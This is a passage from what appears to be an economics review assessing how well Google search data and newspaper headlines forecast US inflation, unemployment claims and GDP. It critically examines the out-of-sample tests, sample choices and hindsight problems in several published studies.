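In the 10 per cent of months with the highest inflation, searches help somewhat more. Adding them lowers the ratio from 0.86 to 0.82 in the model with claims and Michigan expectations, so the typical error shrinks by a little over 2 per cent. The largest gain from searches, from 0.89 to 0.75, comes in the model that also includes the factors. But that model does worse than the benchmark over the whole period, and nobody would have chosen it without knowing that high inflation was coming.

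Briand and colleagues conclude that both searches and headlines have significant predictive power out of sample, especially when inflation is high. Their tests support this much better for headlines than for searches. In Diebold–Mariano tests against the benchmark, several models with headlines beat it at the 10 per cent level, but no model with searches does. The test tends to be too strict when one model contains the other, so this result does not prove that searches are useless.

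Comparison with the simple benchmark can also mislead by overstating what headlines add. Briand and colleagues report that the largest model with headlines cuts the mean squared error by as much as 37 per cent in high-inflation months, but that gain comes from everything in the model. Without headlines, the same model's error is already 0.89 times the benchmark's. Adding headlines lowers that ratio to 0.63, a reduction of 29 per cent. This is still a large gain, and it is the one that measures the predictive value of headlines.

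Adding searches makes forecasts of core inflation, which excludes food and energy, less accurate in the months when searches are supposed to be most useful. In the highest tenth of months, they raise the benchmark's ratio from 1.00 to 1.14, and that of the model with claims and Michigan expectations from 0.95 to 1.10. Searches worsen all seven models in the comparison, while headlines lower the error in all seven. One possible reason is that people search for "inflation" when fuel and food prices jump. A model that uses searches would then forecast a general acceleration in prices after a jump in fuel prices.

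If so, the small gain for overall inflation may also come from fuel. Petrol prices are available every week, but none of these models includes the current month's price. Briand and colleagues do control for petrol, but to explain survey expectations rather than to forecast inflation. Until somebody adds the petrol price to the forecasting equation, it is hard to tell whether searches contain any useful information that petrol prices don't.

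The benchmark also leaves out something that every forecaster knows. An annual rate is roughly the sum of twelve monthly price changes m, so moving two months forward adds two new changes and drops two old ones:

π(t+1) − π(t−1) ≈ [m(t) + m(t+1)] − [m(t−12) + m(t−11)]

The second bracket contains monthly price changes from a year earlier, which are already published. If prices rose unusually fast in those two months, the annual rate will tend to fall when they drop out. A benchmark based only on two past annual rates cannot take this into account. A better benchmark would forecast only the two new monthly changes, and adding either attention measure to it might improve the forecast less.

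### Why headlines do better

Searches track current inflation slightly more closely than headlines do. The correlation with the annual rate is 0.74 for searches and 0.71 for headlines, rising to 0.88 for searches and 0.79 for headlines in high-inflation months. But headlines forecast better at every horizon that Briand and colleagues tried. When past inflation is the only other predictor in the model, searches give ratios of 0.98 for the current month, 0.99 for the next month and 1.02 for the month after that, while headlines give 0.95, 0.92 and 0.92 (lower is better). The gap two months ahead is wider in the highest-inflation months, with ratios of 1.04 for searches and 0.77 for headlines.

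A plausible explanation is that journalists write about what is coming as well as what has happened. A newspaper for investors reports on wholesale prices, wage deals and central bankers' speeches, some of which will affect consumer prices only later. The public mostly looks up inflation once it is already high. Searches therefore correlate strongly with the current inflation rate, which the model will soon have anyway, but do little to predict later changes.

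*Wall Street Journal* headlines are also cleaner data than search volumes, which include queries from students writing term papers. The headline count does not depend on a sample, and a researcher can work out the exact count for any past month from the archive.

In the earlier version of the work, though, Marcellino and Stevanovic found searches more informative than headlines. They used a vector autoregression, a system of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all the others. Unexpected movements in searches accounted for 21 per cent of the model's uncertainty about inflation a year ahead, and those in headlines for 5 per cent. In the 2025 version, which has two more years of data and a different set of variables, the figures are 12 per cent for searches and 17 per cent for headlines. Because the ranking reversed with these changes, it is not very reliable. Both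 sets of figures also come from models fitted to the whole sample, so neither is a forecasting result.

Marcellino and Stevanovic's 2022 forecasting test covered June 2007 to March 2022. They describe the gains over the benchmark for the full period as minor or non-existent, with real improvements only in times of high inflation and since 2020. Adding searches improved forecasts of the current month's consumer price inflation in 11 of 14 models over the full period, in all 14 in the tenth of months with the highest inflation, and in none in the tenth with the lowest. These counts are less decisive than they look because the models share most of their variables and are tested on the same months, so they tend to improve or deteriorate together. The counts also don't measure the size of the gains.

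### Seventeen months

The "high-inflation months" are the 17 months with the highest annual inflation rates, about a tenth of the 171-month test period. They run consecutively from October 2021 to February 2023, so they represent a single episode.

That episode also drives the results for the whole period. The benchmark's root mean squared error was 0.64 percentage points over all months and 1.07 in the highest tenth, so those 17 months supplied a share

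s = (17 × 1.07²) / (171 × 0.64²) ≈ 0.28

of its total squared error. The overall ratio R is a weighted average of the ratio in those months and the ratio in the rest:

R = s·R_high + (1 − s)·R_rest

Solving this for the other 154 months gives a ratio of about 0.99 for headlines, which hardly helped in those months, and 1.01 for searches, which made the forecasts slightly worse. Roughly nine-tenths of the overall gain from headlines came from a tenth of the months. When the model already includes claims and Michigan expectations, the same calculation gives 0.97 with no attention measure, 0.99 with searches and 0.98 with headlines, so neither measure improved the forecasts outside the surge.

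A surge in inflation can easily produce such a pattern. Inflation rose from 1.4 per cent in January 2021 to 9.1 per cent in June 2022. A model fitted mostly to years when inflation stayed near 2 per cent tends to forecast too low during such a rise. Any series that rises over the same months and has a positive coefficient will raise the forecasts and reduce the errors. Freight rates or used-car prices might have worked as well. Headlines performed better than searches, although searches also rose, which suggests that a rising trend alone is not enough to explain the result. But a single surge provides little evidence for distinguishing between the possible predictors.

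The 17 consecutive months are also not 17 independent tests, because a measure that helps in one month of a surge will probably help in the next. If the gains in neighbouring months had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) that faded steadily as the months got further apart, the 17 months would contain about as much information as two or three independent ones.

Briand and colleagues sort the months by the inflation rate that the models were meant to forecast, so their test has the same hindsight problem as Choi and Varian's did with the recession. A usable rule would depend on the latest published rate, such as one that includes searches only when that rate is above the attention threshold of about 3.5 per cent. This rule would have included searches for a few months in 2011 and for about two years from the spring of 2021. Testing it would remove the hindsight but would still rely mostly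 on one surge in inflation.

### The missing years, 2007 to 2009

Briand and colleagues leave 2007 to 2009 out of their main test because every model made very large errors then, which would have dominated the averages. Those years included another large swing in US inflation, which rose to 5.6 per cent in July 2008 and was below −2 per cent a year later.

They are right that the errors in those years were large. Comparing the benchmark's errors with and without those years implies that 36 of 207 months, or 17 per cent, produced over half of the total squared error. But the same argument would justify leaving out the months after 2021, and the case for attention measures depends on those months.

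Restoring the missing years removes most of the overall gain. The ratio for headlines rises from 0.92 to 0.99, and that for searches from 0.99 to 1.00. With claims and Michigan expectations in the model, all three versions are slightly worse than the benchmark, with ratios of 1.02 with no attention measure, 1.03 with searches and 1.02 with headlines. In the tenth of months with the highest inflation, the ratio for searches is still 0.94, while that for headlines rises from 0.74 to 0.87. Briand and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and interpret them as evidence that attention still helps, which is fair for high-inflation months but not for ordinary ones.

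Inflation collapsed in 2008–09 because oil prices crashed and the economy shrank. People who searched for "inflation" in the summer of 2008 were responding to prices that were about to fall, so their searches gave no warning of the drop. A measure that rises when inflation is high will improve forecasts if inflation keeps climbing, but make them worse if it reverses.

Something similar could happen more slowly after the recent surge. The ECB found that newspaper attention to inflation in the euro area declined more gradually than inflation, and Korenok and Munro found a similar lag in searches. A coefficient fitted while inflation was rising would then keep forecasts too high as it fell.

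### Expected inflation

Searches explain people's inflation expectations better than they forecast inflation itself. Briand and colleagues regress each survey's expected inflation on its own previous value and on searches. When searches are one standard deviation higher, professional forecasters expect next-quarter inflation to be 0.31 percentage points higher. The effect falls to 0.11 points for the forecast four quarters ahead. It remains clearly significant when the regression also includes past inflation or petrol prices.

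The results for households are weaker, which is odd for a measure of public attention. In the Michigan survey, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches is associated with expectations that are 0.09 points higher. Once the regression includes the previous month's inflation rate, this drops to 0.05 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.18). Much of the link may reflect households and searchers responding to the same inflation. There is no significant link in the New York Fed's consumer survey (−0.02, p = 0.66), and the effect on firms' expectations in the Atlanta Fed's survey is small and not significant.

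The New York result arises partly because searches had little left to explain. That survey begins only in 2013, and its previous value already accounts for 96 per cent of the variation. Still, if searches reveal how households form expectations, we would expect the two household surveys to give similar results.

If professional forecasters used all available information, nothing known at the time should predict their errors. But Briand and colleagues find that professionals tended to forecast too little inflation when attention was high. Their revisions to their own forecasts accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in their later errors, and adding searches raised this to 32 per cent. Adding headlines instead, in a sample that starts six years earlier, raised the share from 23 to 35 per cent. Professionals might therefore have done better by raising their forecasts when the public was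 searching more. However, these figures are in-sample, and the main forecasting error of the period was underestimating inflation in 2021 and 2022, so almost anything that rose in those years will appear to predict it.

Briand and colleagues go further and argue that greater attention raises inflation by raising expectations. The mechanism is reasonable, since a worker who has read about 8 per cent inflation will ask for a larger pay rise than one who has not. But the evidence depends on separating unexpected changes in attention from changes that prices themselves caused, which is difficult because people can see prices rising before official statistics record the increase. If petrol prices and rents go up in the first week of a month, searches rise at once and measured inflation rises later, even if nobody's wage demands have changed.

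In 2022 Marcellino and Stevanovic used their model to forecast inflation under two scenarios. If searches and headlines both returned to their pre-pandemic averages, inflation would reach 2 per cent by the end of 2023. If both stayed at their March 2022 levels, inflation would stay high. Inflation was 3.4 per cent in December 2023, which does not refute the forecast because attention had not fully returned to normal. But the first scenario does not include a reason for attention to fall, and the most likely reason is that inflation had fallen first.

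### One download, made afterwards

Briand and colleagues note that Google's values vary with the date of the download, but cite Chauvet and colleagues and D'Amuri and Marcucci, who found no substantial differences between days. Briand and colleagues do not mention averaging several downloads, and their series runs to March 2024, so they presumably downloaded the data once, after the test period had ended.

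Medeiros and Pires warn that differences between downloads can produce arbitrary conclusions. The problem is probably modest for this series, since "inflation" is a common search in a large country and the data are monthly. Noise shrinks a regression coefficient roughly in proportion to the share of the variance that is noise, so if 95 per cent of the variation were real, the estimated effect would be only about 5 per cent too small. So small a bias could not explain why headlines do so much better. But a ratio of 0.99 is so close to 1 that another download might well turn the gain into a loss, which would have been easy to check.

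Google's change in how it collected the data in January 2022 is a greater concern, because it came near the start of the 17 decisive months. No forecaster working in 2021 could have had a series collected the same way throughout.

### Tests in calmer years

Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019), in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, ran a test that the recent surge cannot have influenced. They nowcast consumer prices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Japan from September 2012 to December 2016, about 50 months. Their benchmark treats the series y as a slowly moving level plus noise:

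y(t) = μ(t) + error

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + change in level

The rival models add search data to the first equation. They start from about 60 Google Trends categories for each country, rather than a single word, and estimate the probability that each category is useful. Two of the four versions also include queries from Google Correlate, a discontinued tool that returned the searches whose volume over time most resembled a given series.

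All four search models for US prices had a lower root mean squared error than the benchmark when fitted to the whole sample, but a higher one out of sample, by between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Adding searches also made the nowcasts worse in Japan and the United Kingdom. In Germany, the best version cut the error by nearly 4 per cent. In Canada, one version cut it by under 2 per cent and the other made no real difference. Several versions were tested in each of the five countries, so a few gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

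A query's close fit to past data can be misleading. Niesert and colleagues examined 89 Correlate queries that had tracked US consumer prices. For 77 of them, the correlation in the test period was less than half its earlier value. For unemployment, the correlation fell this much for only one query.

Niesert and colleagues suggest that people search in predictable ways about things they know from their own lives, such as losing a job, whereas hardly anyone knows the monthly price index. Another explanation, which fits the attention thresholds, is that US inflation never went above 2.5 per cent during their test, so most people had no reason to look it up, and the remaining searches would have had little to do with prices. Such years are close to the hardest test of search data. Their results and those for 2010 to 2024 both indicate that searches for inflation do not improve forecasts while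 inflation is low.

Niesert and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Guzman as an example of searches improving forecasts of US inflation. Guzman compared a Google index with other indicators of expected inflation, including surveys and the prices of inflation-protected bonds. The search index had the lowest out-of-sample error and appeared to anticipate inflation by 12 months. But Guzman tested searches as a replacement for surveys, and the later US tests suggest that searches add little to a model that keeps the surveys. The 12-month lead is also fragile, because Google's data then covered only about six years, with one large rise and fall in inflation.

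A different choice of searches may be more promising. Bleher and Dimpfl built an index of online searches for prices, reasoning that people look up prices when they are about to buy something. They report that it improves monthly inflation forecasts for both the United States and the euro area. They finished the article in 2021, so the result cannot depend on the 17 months that dominate later tests. Price searches are also closer to the kind that Niesert and colleagues expect to work, because the person searching has a practical purpose. The index would still need to improve on forecasts that use petrol prices and the other figures available within days.

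Studying more countries would not necessarily provide more evidence, because inflation surged almost everywhere in 2021 and 2022 for largely the same reasons. A panel of 30 countries would mostly record the same event 30 times. The useful cases are surges at other times, such as Turkey's in 2018 or Ukraine's in 2014 and 2015. In Ukraine, searches for "inflation" declined while prices rose faster each month, so a model trained to raise its forecast when searches increased would have lowered it.

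## "Jobs" and benefit claims: searches in unemployment forecasts

A search for "file for unemployment" is usually an early step in making the benefit claim that the forecaster wants to predict, while a search for "inflation" or "recession" is rarely part of the event being forecast. Online job searches are also closely tied to the official figures, because the US government generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. Borup and Schütte (2019), in *In search of a job*, cite a 2015 survey in which 34 per cent of Americans called the internet their most important resource for finding work.

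Initial claims are a weekly flow, whereas unemployment is a stock:

unemployed(t) = unemployed(t−1) + newly unemployed(t) − people who found work or stopped looking(t)

Searches about benefits should track the number of newly unemployed people, since most people need to find the claim form only once. Searches for jobs should continue for as long as people are out of work. But employed people also look for better jobs, probably more often when the economy is strong, which makes the index for "jobs" a less accurate measure of unemployment.

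Hurricanes provide the best evidence that people search in order to claim. News of a recession can make people with secure jobs look up unemployment, whereas a hurricane puts many people in one state out of work within days. Aaronson and co-authors used storms such as Katrina, Sandy and Harvey to measure the link. According to the Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023), the method amounts to the regression

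log(state claims / US claims) = a + ε·log(state searches / US searches) + error

Dividing by the national figures removes the effects of national news and the national business cycle. Estimates of ε are around 1, so 1 per cent more searches go with about 1 per cent more claims.

The index still captures only a sample of claimants. *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* (Tuhkuri, 2016) uses the 13 most popular of 125 benefit-related terms, which Americans searched for about 270,000 times a month. Initial claims averaged nearly 400,000 a week in roughly the same years, so there was about one such search for every six claims.

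### "Jobs" against 520 models

*The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2017) is the best-known test on the monthly US unemployment rate. The 2012 version compared 520 linear models. Some used searches for "jobs" minus searches for "Steve Jobs". The others used past unemployment, with or without initial benefit claims. D'Amuri and Marcucci first fitted the search models to only 38 months of data, from January 2004 to February 2007, and then forecast unemployment up to June 2011.

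Since a forecaster without search data could use a much longer history, they fitted the models without searches twice, once to data starting in 2004 and once to data starting in 1967. The table gives the mean squared error of the best model with "jobs", divided by that of the best model without searches.

| Months ahead | Rival fitted to data from 2004 | Rival fitted to data from 1967 |
|---|---|---|
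| 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Combining "jobs" with "collect unemployment" and "job center" in one index lowered the ratios further, to 0.72 and 0.82 at one month and 0.60 and 0.78 at three months.

The comparison with the longer history is the one that matters in practice. At one month, both the best search model and its long-sample rival included initial claims, so this test is harder than Choi and Varian's, whose benchmarks used only the target's own past. A ratio of 0.93 means the typical error is about 4 per cent smaller. Diebold–Mariano tests found no significant difference between the best search model and the long-sample rivals at any horizon.

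The comparison also favoured models with searches because there were more of them. By a count of the model list, 264 of the 520 models contained searches, against 128 in each group of rivals. D'Amuri and Marcucci ranked the models by their errors in the test period, and the smallest of 264 errors will tend to be lower than the smallest of 128 even if searches do not improve forecasts. In the results for individual states, models with searches took 70 per cent of the top five places for forecasts one month ahead, 62 per cent at two months and 39 per cent at three. Given their share of the models, they would take about 51 per cent by chance, so the state results support a gain at one and two months but not at three.

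Two of their checks show that a search term's high correlation with unemployment does not guarantee better forecasts. "Collect unemployment" had a correlation of 0.97 with the unemployment rate, higher than several measures based on claims, yet models using it never beat the best long-sample rival. They also used Google Correlate to find the search that best matched unemployment before the test period. The result was "dos", which had a correlation of 0.98 but no obvious connection to work. No model using "dos" finished in the top 15, while models using "jobs" took most of those places.

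D'Amuri and Marcucci then compared their forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of about 30 economists. When both had the same monthly figures, the search model's mean squared error was about two-thirds lower than the survey's over 17 quarters. But the search model was not significantly better than the best time-series models without searches, so much of its advantage over the economists may come from how time-series models use the latest monthly unemployment rate.

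The 2017 version added models based on business and consumer surveys to the comparison. Search models beat most of the alternatives, but models using employers' expectations over a longer period did better at short horizons. Searches were especially useful at the start of the 2007–09 recession.

### How long the gain lasts

Tuhkuri used one simple model instead of several hundred and reached a more modest conclusion. The benchmark predicts unemployment from its value in the previous month and a year earlier, and a second model adds searches for the 13 benefit-related terms. Each forecast uses a model fitted to the previous 48 months. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the unemployment rate.

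| Forecast for | 2008 to October 2014: benchmark | With searches | Recession only: benchmark | With searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same month | 4.58 | 4.38 | 7.17 | 5.88 |
| 1 month ahead | 7.57 | 7.01 | 11.69 | 7.66 |
| 2 months ahead | 9.48 | 9.85 | 15.60 | 14.89 |
| 3 months ahead | 10.40 | 11.06 | 20.57 | 25.57 |
| 4 months ahead | 11.10 | 13.02 | 26.07 | 35.06 |

Over the whole period, searches reduced the error by 4 per cent for the same month and 7 per cent for the next, but increased it at two to five months ahead. They reduced it by 10 per cent at six months, but this was probably luck, given the increases at the four horizons before it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

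The short-term gain comes entirely from the recession. Outside the recession, adding searches slightly raised the average error, from about 3.9 to 4.0 per cent for the same month and from about 6.4 to 6.8 per cent for the next month. The gain of 34 per cent one month ahead during the recession is large and significant, but it comes from a single downturn, and forecasters learned its dates only later.

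Tuhkuri also found that the search model captured the initial rise in unemployment but then produced forecasts that were too low. That makes sense if benefit searches measure the flow into unemployment. Once layoffs slow, fewer people search for how to claim benefits, but those already out of work may remain so for a year or more.

Tuhkuri attributes the larger gains in D'Amuri and Marcucci partly to their choice of the best of more than 500 models. The criticism is fair, but Tuhkuri's own benchmark is easier to beat because it leaves out initial claims. The studies also used different kinds of searches, which affects how far ahead they can forecast.

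### Many job-related terms at once

Borup and Schütte forecast US employment growth using data from 2004 to 2018. They began with ten terms that Google's advertising tool associates with "jobs", such as "part time jobs", "career" and "job vacancies". For each, they added up to 25 related searches from Google Trends. After removing duplicates, rare terms and irrelevant ones such as "nose job", they had 173 series. They averaged each series over downloads on 20 days.

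For every forecast, an elastic net, a relative of LASSO that copes better with groups of similar terms, first picks ten of the 173 search terms. A random forest of 400 decision trees then turns the ten series into a forecast. Each tree divides past months into groups, for example by whether interest in "job fair" was high or low, and predicts the average employment growth in the matching group. The forest averages the 400 predictions. This allows for non-linear effects, but the forest cannot forecast a fall deeper than any in its 48 months of data, because every prediction is an average of past outcomes.

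The accuracy measure is

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / squared errors of the recent average)

where the "recent average" forecast is simply average growth over the fitting window. Zero means no improvement on that average, and a negative value means the model did worse. The table gives R² for the random forest with different data. The last column shows the mean squared error with job searches and standard series together, divided by the error with the standard series alone.

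| Months ahead | "Jobs" searches | "Unemployment" searches | 128 standard series | "Jobs" searches and standard series | Relative error from adding searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 49% | 38% | 39% | 46% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 52% | 27% | 38% | 43% | 0.92 |
| 9 | 57% | 16% | 18% | 34% | 0.81 |
| 12 | 59% | 12% | −10% | 23% | 0.70 |

The standard series include employment by industry, production, interest rates, share prices and consumer sentiment, so the last column measures added predictive value much better than a comparison with past unemployment alone. It shows a gain at every horizon, but the result depends somewhat on the method. With bagging, which averages many regressions and suits the standard series better at short horizons, adding searches raised the error by 2 per cent at one month but cut it by 25 per cent at six months.

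Terms related to "unemployment", most of them about benefits, forecast as well as job terms one month ahead but less well at longer horizons. This helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Tuhkuri used benefit terms and found no reliable gain beyond a month, while D'Amuri and Marcucci used "jobs" and found gains that grew with the horizon. Benefit searches mostly reflect layoffs that have already happened. Searches for part-time work or career changes may start earlier, when people expect a layoff or their hours fall, although Borup and Schütte have no data on who searched or why.

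The gains at nine and twelve months call for some caution because the target is average growth over the whole horizon. Neighbouring twelve-month forecasts therefore share most of their months, and the test contains only about ten separate years. Most models gained most of their advantage over the recent average during the recession and early recovery. The standard series then did very badly at long horizons in 2010 and 2011, which accounts for much of the gap. Fitting the search model to all past data instead of the latest 48 months lowers its twelve-month R² from 59 to 32 per cent.

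The choice of terms may also reflect some hindsight. Borup and Schütte apparently took Google's lists of related searches from the whole period, which a forecaster in 2009 could not have done. They ran a placebo test, replacing the searches 10,000 times with artificial series that behaved similarly over time but had no connection with employment. The real searches beat every placebo run. But the placebos had a median R² of 7 per cent at one month and 12 per cent at three, so a small positive R² from this method is not evidence that searches help predict employment.

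### Spring 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, the latest claims figures gave almost no sign of the coming surge. On 23 March, *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches* (Williams, 2020) forecast more than 1.6 million claims for the week that had just ended, about twice the previous record. The official figure, published three days later, was about twice the forecast, but a model based on the previous week's claims would have forecast less than a tenth of the official figure.

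A regression fitted to ordinary weeks includes no data on searches or claims at such high levels. Aaronson and co-authors therefore used their hurricane estimates. If ε, the elasticity of claims with respect to searches, is 1, a tenfold rise in searches produces a tenfold rise in forecast claims, even though the country as a whole has never had such a shock. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner used searches for "file for unemployment" in each state.

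Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, ran the most detailed test. They used 103 terms, chosen only from data up to 2014, and the latest seven days of searches for each. With one past value of claims, that gives

7 × 103 + 1 = 722 predictors

for only about 520 weeks of data, so they used LASSO, the elastic net and neural networks. They made a new forecast every day, from ten days before the official release to the day before it.

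From January 2015 to early August 2020, every search model had a lower root mean squared error than a benchmark based on past claims. For unadjusted claims, the search models reduced the error by an average of about 25 per cent ten days before the release and about 55 per cent three days before, when the search data covered exactly the week in question. The largest reduction was 63 per cent.

Nearly all of the search models' advantage comes from a few weeks in 2020. For forecasts made after the previous week's figure was available, the benchmark's root mean squared error was 352,507 claims over about 290 weeks. Five misses of 2.7 million claims each would produce about that error even if the other 285 forecasts were perfect. Before the pandemic, past claims were the most important predictor in every model, and the search terms mattered little. Borup and colleagues tested this directly and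 found that the search models' advantage grew as claims, deaths and workplace closures increased.

Before the first huge weekly claims figure was in the data, most of the search models gave the search terms too little weight to forecast it well, although one neural network came closer than the rest. When Borup and colleagues refitted the models with that week included, the forecasts improved considerably. By contrast, the benchmark's earliest forecast for the third week of April, which relied on claims from two weeks before, was far too high.

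Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, found that models with Google Trends did worse than the alternatives in nearly all periods. Their best model near the start of the crisis used the dates on which states declared an emergency. Models based on past claims performed badly at first but caught up fairly quickly, because once claims in the millions had been published, those figures contained most of the information that searches would have added. A working-paper version, *Nowcasting UI Claims*, reports that all models missed the initial shock.

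Larson and Sinclair used only a few search terms, so the 103 daily series that Borup and colleagues used might have done better in Larson and Sinclair's comparison. But Borup and colleagues compared their models only with past claims. An emergency declaration is public as soon as a governor signs it, so a forecaster could have used it at least as easily as search data. Neither study tested whether adding the 103 terms improves a model that already contains the declarations, which would settle the disagreement.

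### Benefit rules and news about them

News about benefits can prompt searches by people who are not about to claim. The number of searches per claim can also rise, for example when new rules bring in first-time claimants who need more help, or when a failing website delays claims and people keep searching while they wait.

Tuhkuri's index jumped in July 2010, when President Obama signed an extension of unemployment benefits, and again in January 2014, when the extension ended. Neither jump reflected a sudden rise in unemployment. Controlling for them made the gains from searches about 10 per cent larger, so the two episodes only slightly weakened the overall result.

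The rule changes of 2020 were much larger. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment* (2020) compared searches and claims in 42 metropolitan areas across four states from March to May. Across weeks in the same area, 1 per cent more searches went with 0.91 per cent more claims. The figure fell to 0.37 per cent after the analysts also removed whatever was common to each state in each week. This suggests that state rules, national programmes and news about them drove part of the link. But the lower figure probably understates the useful part of the link, because the adjustment would also remove the effect of a lockdown that put people out of work across a whole state.

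Congress also created a programme for self-employed people and others who did not qualify for ordinary benefits. These people searched for how to apply, but the usual count of initial claims left them out. The Chicago Fed's *Another Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment Insurance* (2020) found that in California, a 1 per cent increase in searches was associated with only a 0.45 per cent increase in claims in 2020, compared with 0.90 per cent in the 2007–09 recession. Including the new programme's claims reduced the average error of the fitted values for California by about a quarter.

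The new programme convincingly explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. In weekly data for all states, the coefficient was 1.00 without the extra claims and rose only to 1.04 with them. The California estimate for 2020 also uses just 52 monthly observations from the state's metropolitan areas and is much less precise than the earlier one.

A forecaster can reduce these problems by adding the dates of rule changes to the model and by choosing the target carefully. Searches by people outside the official count add error to a forecast of that count, but they may help measure how many people have lost their income, including those the count misses.

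### After the pandemic

The link between searches and claims survived the pandemic, at least at first. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, the Chicago Fed repeated the hurricane analysis with data from six months before and after the storm. It again found that 1 per cent more searches went with about 1 per cent more claims, despite the upheaval in the benefit system since 2020.

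National searches and claims also moved closely together from January to October 2022, after which claims rose somewhat more than searches. The Chicago Fed suggested treating part of the rise in claims with caution, partly because of reports that fraudulent applications in Massachusetts had inflated the national total. A search index may be a useful check on such fraud, since someone filing false claims in bulk has little need to look up how to apply. But for the same reason, a model that used searches to predict the official number would have underestimated it.

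This is evidence that the relationship between searches and claims has lasted, but the Chicago Fed did not test whether adding searches reduces forecast errors. Earlier studies suggest that the gains would be small in calm years. Hurricane Ian also came two months before the release of ChatGPT, so data from it cannot show whether newly unemployed people now ask chatbots about benefits instead of searching. If they do, a coefficient estimated in 2022 would forecast too few claims in the next wave of layoffs.

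## National output: search categories in early GDP estimates

A single well-chosen phrase can work for benefit claims, but no phrase corresponds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, so forecasters who estimate GDP from searches use many series at once, on subjects such as car brands, hotels, freight and bankruptcy. Google's ready-made categories and topics help because they work across languages and save the forecaster from listing every make of car. They can also mislead, as Woloszko (2020) found in *Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends*. In Canada, the topic "unemployment benefits" consisted mostly of French keywords, so it represented Quebec rather than the whole country.

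Agencies usually publish the first estimate of a quarter's GDP at least four weeks after the quarter ends. Until then, forecasters rely on monthly business surveys and slower figures such as industrial production. Search data are available sooner than these sources, and how much they add to a forecast depends largely on how much sooner.

### Too many series for too few quarters

Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, estimated quarterly growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. They used weekly search data that Google supplies to the European Central Bank, with 296 series per country. For the euro area, they combined the series from six countries, for a total of 1,776. But search data begin in 2004, so they had only about 35 quarters of GDP growth to learn from before their test began in 2014. When a regression has more coefficients than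 observations, many different sets of coefficients fit the past data perfectly, and most of them forecast badly.

Ferrara and Simoni deal with this in two steps. They begin with preselection, running a separate regression for each search series x:

y(t) = a + b·survey(t) + c·production(t) + d·x(t) + error

A series is kept only if the coefficient d is large relative to its standard error. The survey and production are already in the equation, so the series has to add information that they don't provide. But if the cut-off lets 5 per cent of useless series pass, about 89 of the 1,776 could be kept even if all were useless, which is more than the number of quarters.

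They then estimate all the remaining coefficients together by ridge regression, a form of shrinkage. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + α × (sum of squared coefficients)

The second term penalises large coefficients, and a higher α pulls them closer to zero. Unlike LASSO, ridge regression does not usually set any of them to exactly zero. Ferrara and Simoni choose α with a formula that estimates how well the model would predict new data.

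Suppose searches for "mortgage" and "home loan" have a correlation of 0.98. Both series have a variance of 1, and their covariances with GDP growth are 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows the results of applying least squares and ridge regression to them, with forecasts given as deviations from average growth.

| Method | Coefficient on "mortgage" | Coefficient on "home loan" | Forecast if both series are at 1 | Forecast if "home loan" is at 0.5 |
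|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (α = 0) | 2.73 | −2.27 | 0.45 | 1.59 |
| Ridge (α = 0.2) | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Least squares turns a slight difference between two nearly identical series into huge coefficients with opposite signs. This does no harm while the series match, but if sampling noise lowers "home loan" to 0.5, the least-squares forecast more than triples, while the ridge forecast hardly changes. However, ridge regression also shrinks coefficients that should be large.

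### A separate model for every week

Ferrara and Simoni divide a quarter into thirteen weeks and fit a separate model for each week, using the average of the search data since the quarter began. In the euro area, the monthly surveys arrive in weeks 5, 9 and 13, and industrial production for the first month arrives in week 11. US production figures come out about four weeks earlier.

The table gives the relative error, calculated from their results. This is the root mean squared error of the model that includes preselected searches, the survey and production, divided by the root mean squared error of a model with only official data.

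| Test | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 11 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2014–16 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| United States, 2014–16 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Germany, 2014–16 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Euro area, 2017–18 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| United States, 2017–18 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Euro area, 2008–09 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
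| United States, 2008–09 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Germany, 2008–09 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.31 |

In the euro area in 2014–16, a model using only searches had an error of 0.30 percentage points in week 1 and 0.29 in week 13, so twelve more weeks of search data barely helped. The first survey, which arrived in week 5, helped much more, cutting the combined model's error from 0.25 to 0.17. In the United States, the survey cut the error from 0.47 to 0.41, and by then adding searches to the survey did not improve the estimate.

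The results for 2017–18 look far better, with errors often cut by half through the end of the quarter. However, the benchmark's error for Germany rises from 0.36 percentage points in week 11 to 0.64 in week 13, after another survey is added. A forecaster would not keep using an equation that got so much worse with more information. The tests are also small, covering nine quarters in 2014–16, eight in 2017–18 and six in the recession.

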